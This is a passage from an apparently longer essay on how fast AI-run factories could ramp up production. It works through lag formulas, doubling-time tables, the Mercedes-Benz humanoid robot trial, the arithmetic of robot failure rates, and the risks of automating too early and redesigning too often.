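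The formula suggests that the discount isn't small. With their range of gains from AI and no lag, capital would double in roughly four to nine months. A one-year lag raises that to between 10 and 15 months. Their conclusion that the doubling time is on the order of a year still holds, but only because they expected such large gains from AI management. Their second method, based on how fast a robot pays for itself, first gave five months. They rejected that figure partly because it would mean building factories in weeks, about 50 times as fast as today, and raised the estimate to between one and two years before allowing for cheaper AI labour. That method therefore already includes a rough discount for construction time.

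### Delays that AI could shorten

AI could probably help most with delays caused by missing or misplaced information. Production-line software is the clearest example. Tesla's best engineers spent months reprogramming the robots on its module line, and AI systems can now write and test code much faster. AI systems can also practise on simulated lines. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), Google has a model that turns real scenes into simulated training data for robots and analyses why they failed at a task.

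Checking designs is another good candidate. Ford's engineers had to redraw the whole B-24 because Consolidated's blueprints were unreliable. An AI system could compare thousands of drawings in hours and flag gaps before anyone ordered tooling. It could also keep the kind of production records that some of Boeing's partners lost. It is much harder to say whether it would have caught the 787's weak wing-body join, since engineers at three experienced companies missed it.

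Better scheduling could help in a more limited way. An AI planner might have seen that the 787's fasteners had to be ordered 60 weeks ahead, which would have made the wait routine instead of a crisis. But a planner needs accurate data, and Boeing's shared warning system failed because some suppliers did not enter any. Small suppliers may be slow to improve. Brett Conner of the Society of Manufacturing Engineers told CUNY Journalism that "small and medium businesses are always lagging" in adopting new technology, and large manufacturers depend on them for materials and parts. An AI-run factory could still have to wait for parts from a small supplier that works as it did in 2020.

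Factories could also copy lessons from each other much faster. Once a robot has learned a job in one plant, its owner can load the same software onto robots everywhere else. BMW has started to organise this by setting up a centre for AI in production and beginning a humanoid pilot in Leipzig after finishing one in South Carolina (Torka, *BMW Group to deploy humanoid robots in production in Germany*). Plants have a good deal to copy, because the best tenth in a typical American industry produce about 50% more than the average from the same inputs. Binder credits AI with closing only about a third of that gap, because much of it comes from prices, location and measurement error.

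### Delays that are harder to remove

*The AI industrial explosion part 3* estimates that, even with no queue, a large power transformer takes about three months to build, an airframe nine to 12 months and a ship's hull about a year. Binder assumes that AI could start up heavy industrial plants about three times as fast, but lists several steps that would stay slow for physical reasons: concrete has to harden, the heat-resistant linings of furnaces have to cure, and chip plants have to raise their yields batch by batch. Construction looks easier to speed up. Binder thinks robot crews working nonstop could build a factory in three to six months, so the average piece of capital would wait two or three months before it is used.

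Testing many parts at once shortens some endurance tests but not others. To be 95% confident that a part fails at random no more than once in 10,000 hours, engineers need about 30,000 hours of testing without a failure. They can run 30 parts side by side and finish in six weeks. That doesn't work for wear, because if a gear starts to crack after 7,000 hours, 30 gears that run for 1,000 hours each will show no cracks. At normal speed, an 8,000-hour test takes 11 months even if the machine never stops. Engineers can speed up such tests with heavier loads or higher temperatures, and AI could help them choose realistic ones, but somebody still has to check that the accelerated test produces the same kind of crack as ordinary use.

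Certification depends on another organisation. AI could prepare the evidence for an aircraft seat much faster, and a regulator could use AI to read it, but the seat would still need a crash test and the regulator would still have to make a decision. Binder responds to general worries about regulation by arguing that if one country or state blocks the robots, the factories will move to another. This argument is stronger for robot factories than for airliners, which need approval wherever they fly. But the machines that matter most for growth, such as lathes, motors and excavators, need far less approval than aircraft, so certification might slow an automated economy less than it slowed Boeing.

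Some faults appear only in production. A fault that affects one unit in 500 has only an 18% chance of appearing in a trial run of 100 units, but at 5,000 units a week it appears about ten times a week. Tesla's parts lifters had a similar problem, which was tolerable at low speed and serious at high speed. A good simulation can reveal some of these problems in advance if engineers know the physics, but RAND's results on plants that handle solids suggest that they often don't.

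Removing some causes of delay makes the others more important. The economists Jones and Tonetti make a similar argument about automation in general. When a product needs many tasks, the ones that improve slowly hold back output, even if machines do the rest. In their preliminary model, which uses ChatGPT to estimate how fast tasks are being automated, output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would be without the speedup. The model assumes that people keep doing some of the work, which the forecasts of yearly doubling do not, so its result is little direct evidence about those forecasts. But the argument still applies to a factory whose software is ready months before its electrical transformer.

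The next table starts from an economy that would double every year without lags and shows what happens if AI removes different amounts of friction.

| Effect of AI | Lag | Share of stated capacity sustained | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes none of the friction | 12 months | 70% | 2.0 years |
| Halves the lag and the shortfall | 6 months | 85% | 1.5 years |
| Removes three-quarters of both | 3 months | 93% | 1.2 years |
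| Makes both worse | 24 months | 50% | 3.1 years |

Halving the friction seems a reasonable guess for the first few generations of factories, because roughly half of the causes of delay in the recorded cases were problems with software, records and planning. Output would then grow about tenfold in five years, which is a third of what yearly doubling would give but still far faster than any economy has ever grown. The guess could easily be wrong in either direction, and there is little evidence from real factories.

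### The Mercedes-Benz trial

Some of the best recent evidence comes from a trial that Google DeepMind announced in November 2026 with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes the software as Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model, a type of AI that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, worked on active production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Its job was kitting, which meant taking loose metal brackets from bins in the order the line needed them and placing them in the right containers. One AI model kept track of the work and another moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

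The trial supports the idea that robots can learn a factory job quickly. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of extra training had greatly improved the model and that it lost little performance when it moved to the real line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). But reaching that point took a long time. Mercedes was already exploring uses for an earlier Apollo in March 2024, according to Axios' *Humanoid robots are joining Mercedes' assembly line* (2024). Assembly reported that Mercedes later had Apollo robots move parts and collect data at its Berlin plant. Nearly 32 months after the first announcement, the project was still a proof of concept.

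Google did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line was moving, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out. The number of attempts matters because a robot that succeeds 24 times out of 25 scores 96%, but its true success rate could plausibly be from about 80% to nearly 100%. With 960 successes out of 1,000, the range narrows to 95% to 97%.

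### One failure in 25

A robot that handles one bracket a minute with a 96% success rate fails about once every 25 minutes. If each car needs a kit of ten brackets and the failures are independent, only 66% of kits (0.96^10) are complete and correct on the first attempt.

If the robot notices each failure, such as a dropped bracket, and retries once with the same chance of success, it gets 99.84% of brackets and 98% of kits right. If it puts the wrong bracket in the box without noticing, a worker or another robot finds the mistake later, perhaps after the car has moved on. If half of the failures go unnoticed, retries can't raise the share of correct kits above about 82%. Google's overall figure doesn't separate noticed failures from unnoticed ones.

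A 96% success rate may already be useful if people are nearby to fix failures. If each fix takes two minutes, one worker could look after about ten such robots. The robots would do most of the work, and a small stock of finished kits would keep the line moving during fixes.

A factory without people needs much better robots. On a line of 50 stations with one robot at each, if every robot succeeds 96% of the time and nobody helps, only 13% of units get through without a failure. For 90% to get through, each robot has to succeed 99.8% of the time, or fail about once in 475 attempts, which is about one-nineteenth of the failure rate in the trial. If each new model halved the failure rate, reaching that level would take between four and five more models.

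Other trials have had similar results. A wheeled humanoid worked for more than eight hours at a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, moving 60 containers an hour with a success rate above 90%, according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens’ Erlangen plant* (2026). That rate allows up to 48 failures in a shift of about 480 moves. The Chinese company Xiaomi reports a 98% success rate for its humanoids in assembly, or one failure in 50, according to All About Industries' *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly*.

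Robots are also much better at some jobs than at others. In Google's tests, the new model closed the lid of a toolbox 93% of the time, moved a hanging mug to a table 75% of the time, and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The previous model's success rates were 0%, 29% and 0%. Progress that fast is a good reason not to treat the remaining failures as permanent. But a new factory has many different jobs, and the hardest may determine how fast it ramps up.

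### Learning ten times as much from each unit

Davidson has suggested another way AI could speed up a ramp. A reader of the forecast argued that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would need fewer units to learn the same lesson. Davidson replied that it might learn ten times as much from each experiment and each unit. The learning curve would keep the same slope, but the factory would get a one-time jump, as if it had already built ten times as many units.

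Under Wright's law, the gain from that jump is worthwhile but not enormous. With the slope for jet engines, ten times the experience cuts the labour per unit by 44%. If the cost of building factories fell by as much, an economy that doubled every year would instead double in just under seven months. With a one-year lag, though, doubling would take 13 months instead of 19, because faster learning doesn't shorten the wait for a factory to learn from.

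The reader thought the slope might change, and gave the example of a rope bridge. Modern engineers can calculate the strength of the ropes and build a safe bridge on the first attempt, whereas ancient builders might have needed about a thousand failures. The argument is good where the theory is strong. Davidson accepted that superintelligence might find better ways to develop technology, and that the gain could be far larger than tenfold.

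The Model 3 fits Davidson's suggestion fairly well. Tesla had built about 219,000 of the cars before the first quarter in which it averaged 5,000 a week. If it had learned ten times as much from each car, it might have needed only 22,000, a number it passed in the second quarter of 2018, nearly a year earlier. The ramp could have been faster still, because early improvements would also have raised output. But Tesla also had to wait for new equipment, including the module line from Germany and a second general assembly line, and cleverer engineers could have eliminated only part of those waits. Amazon's satellite plant is also encouraging, because its engineers shortened some tests from weeks to hours without superintelligence.

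The suggestion fits the 787 and the F-35 much less well. Boeing needed only one unfinished rear fuselage to learn that Vought was far behind, and learning ten times as much from it would not have produced the missing parts. On the F-35, some cracks appear only after thousands of simulated flight hours. An AI system might understand a crack better once it appears, or predict it from the design, but it can't learn from a crack that hasn't formed. Better learning is therefore likely to help most where companies repeat a quick process many times, and least where each result takes months.

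### Too much automation and too many new designs

AI could also delay ramps. Owners who trust the technology may automate jobs before robots can do them reliably, as Tesla did with its parts lifters. Many manufacturers are wary of this. Those CUNY Journalism interviewed generally preferred robots built for a specific task to general-purpose humanoids. Kyle Crum, who runs a precision manufacturing firm in Wisconsin, complained that technology companies often offer solutions to problems manufacturers don't have.

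Tesla recovered by bringing people back to the line, which gets harder once a company has laid off the people who knew the job. If robots were as flexible as people, they could fill in just as well, and too much automation would be a much smaller risk. The dangerous period comes before that, when robots are good enough that owners are tempted to remove the workers but still fail once in 25 attempts.

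Flexible robots might also make it cheaper to change a design, which Ford's steel dies at Willow Run made more expensive. Path Robotics sells welding machines that detect differences between parts and adjust to them. A representative of the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls, one of its partners, hopes they will help when the yard needs "10,000 things done just once". But welding is only one step, and a new design can still bring new parts, new suppliers and new faults.

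If AI makes design nearly free, owners may redesign their factories so often that each generation has to ramp up from the beginning. Under the formula, a redesign that adds ΔL years of lag is worthwhile only if it raises productivity by more than a factor of e^(rΔL). In an economy that grows by 3% a year, six extra months cancel an improvement of only 1.5%, so almost any useful redesign is worthwhile. In one that doubles every 1.3 years, they cancel an improvement of 30%, so a new factory design that was 20% more productive but took six months longer to get working would slow the economy's growth.

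An owner can avoid most of that loss by trying the new design in one factory while the others keep copying the old one. The delay then affects only a small part of the economy's capacity, and later factories can copy the new design once it works. Intel does something close to this with its chip plants. This approach requires owners to keep building a design they know is second best, which may be difficult for companies that compete to have the newest one.
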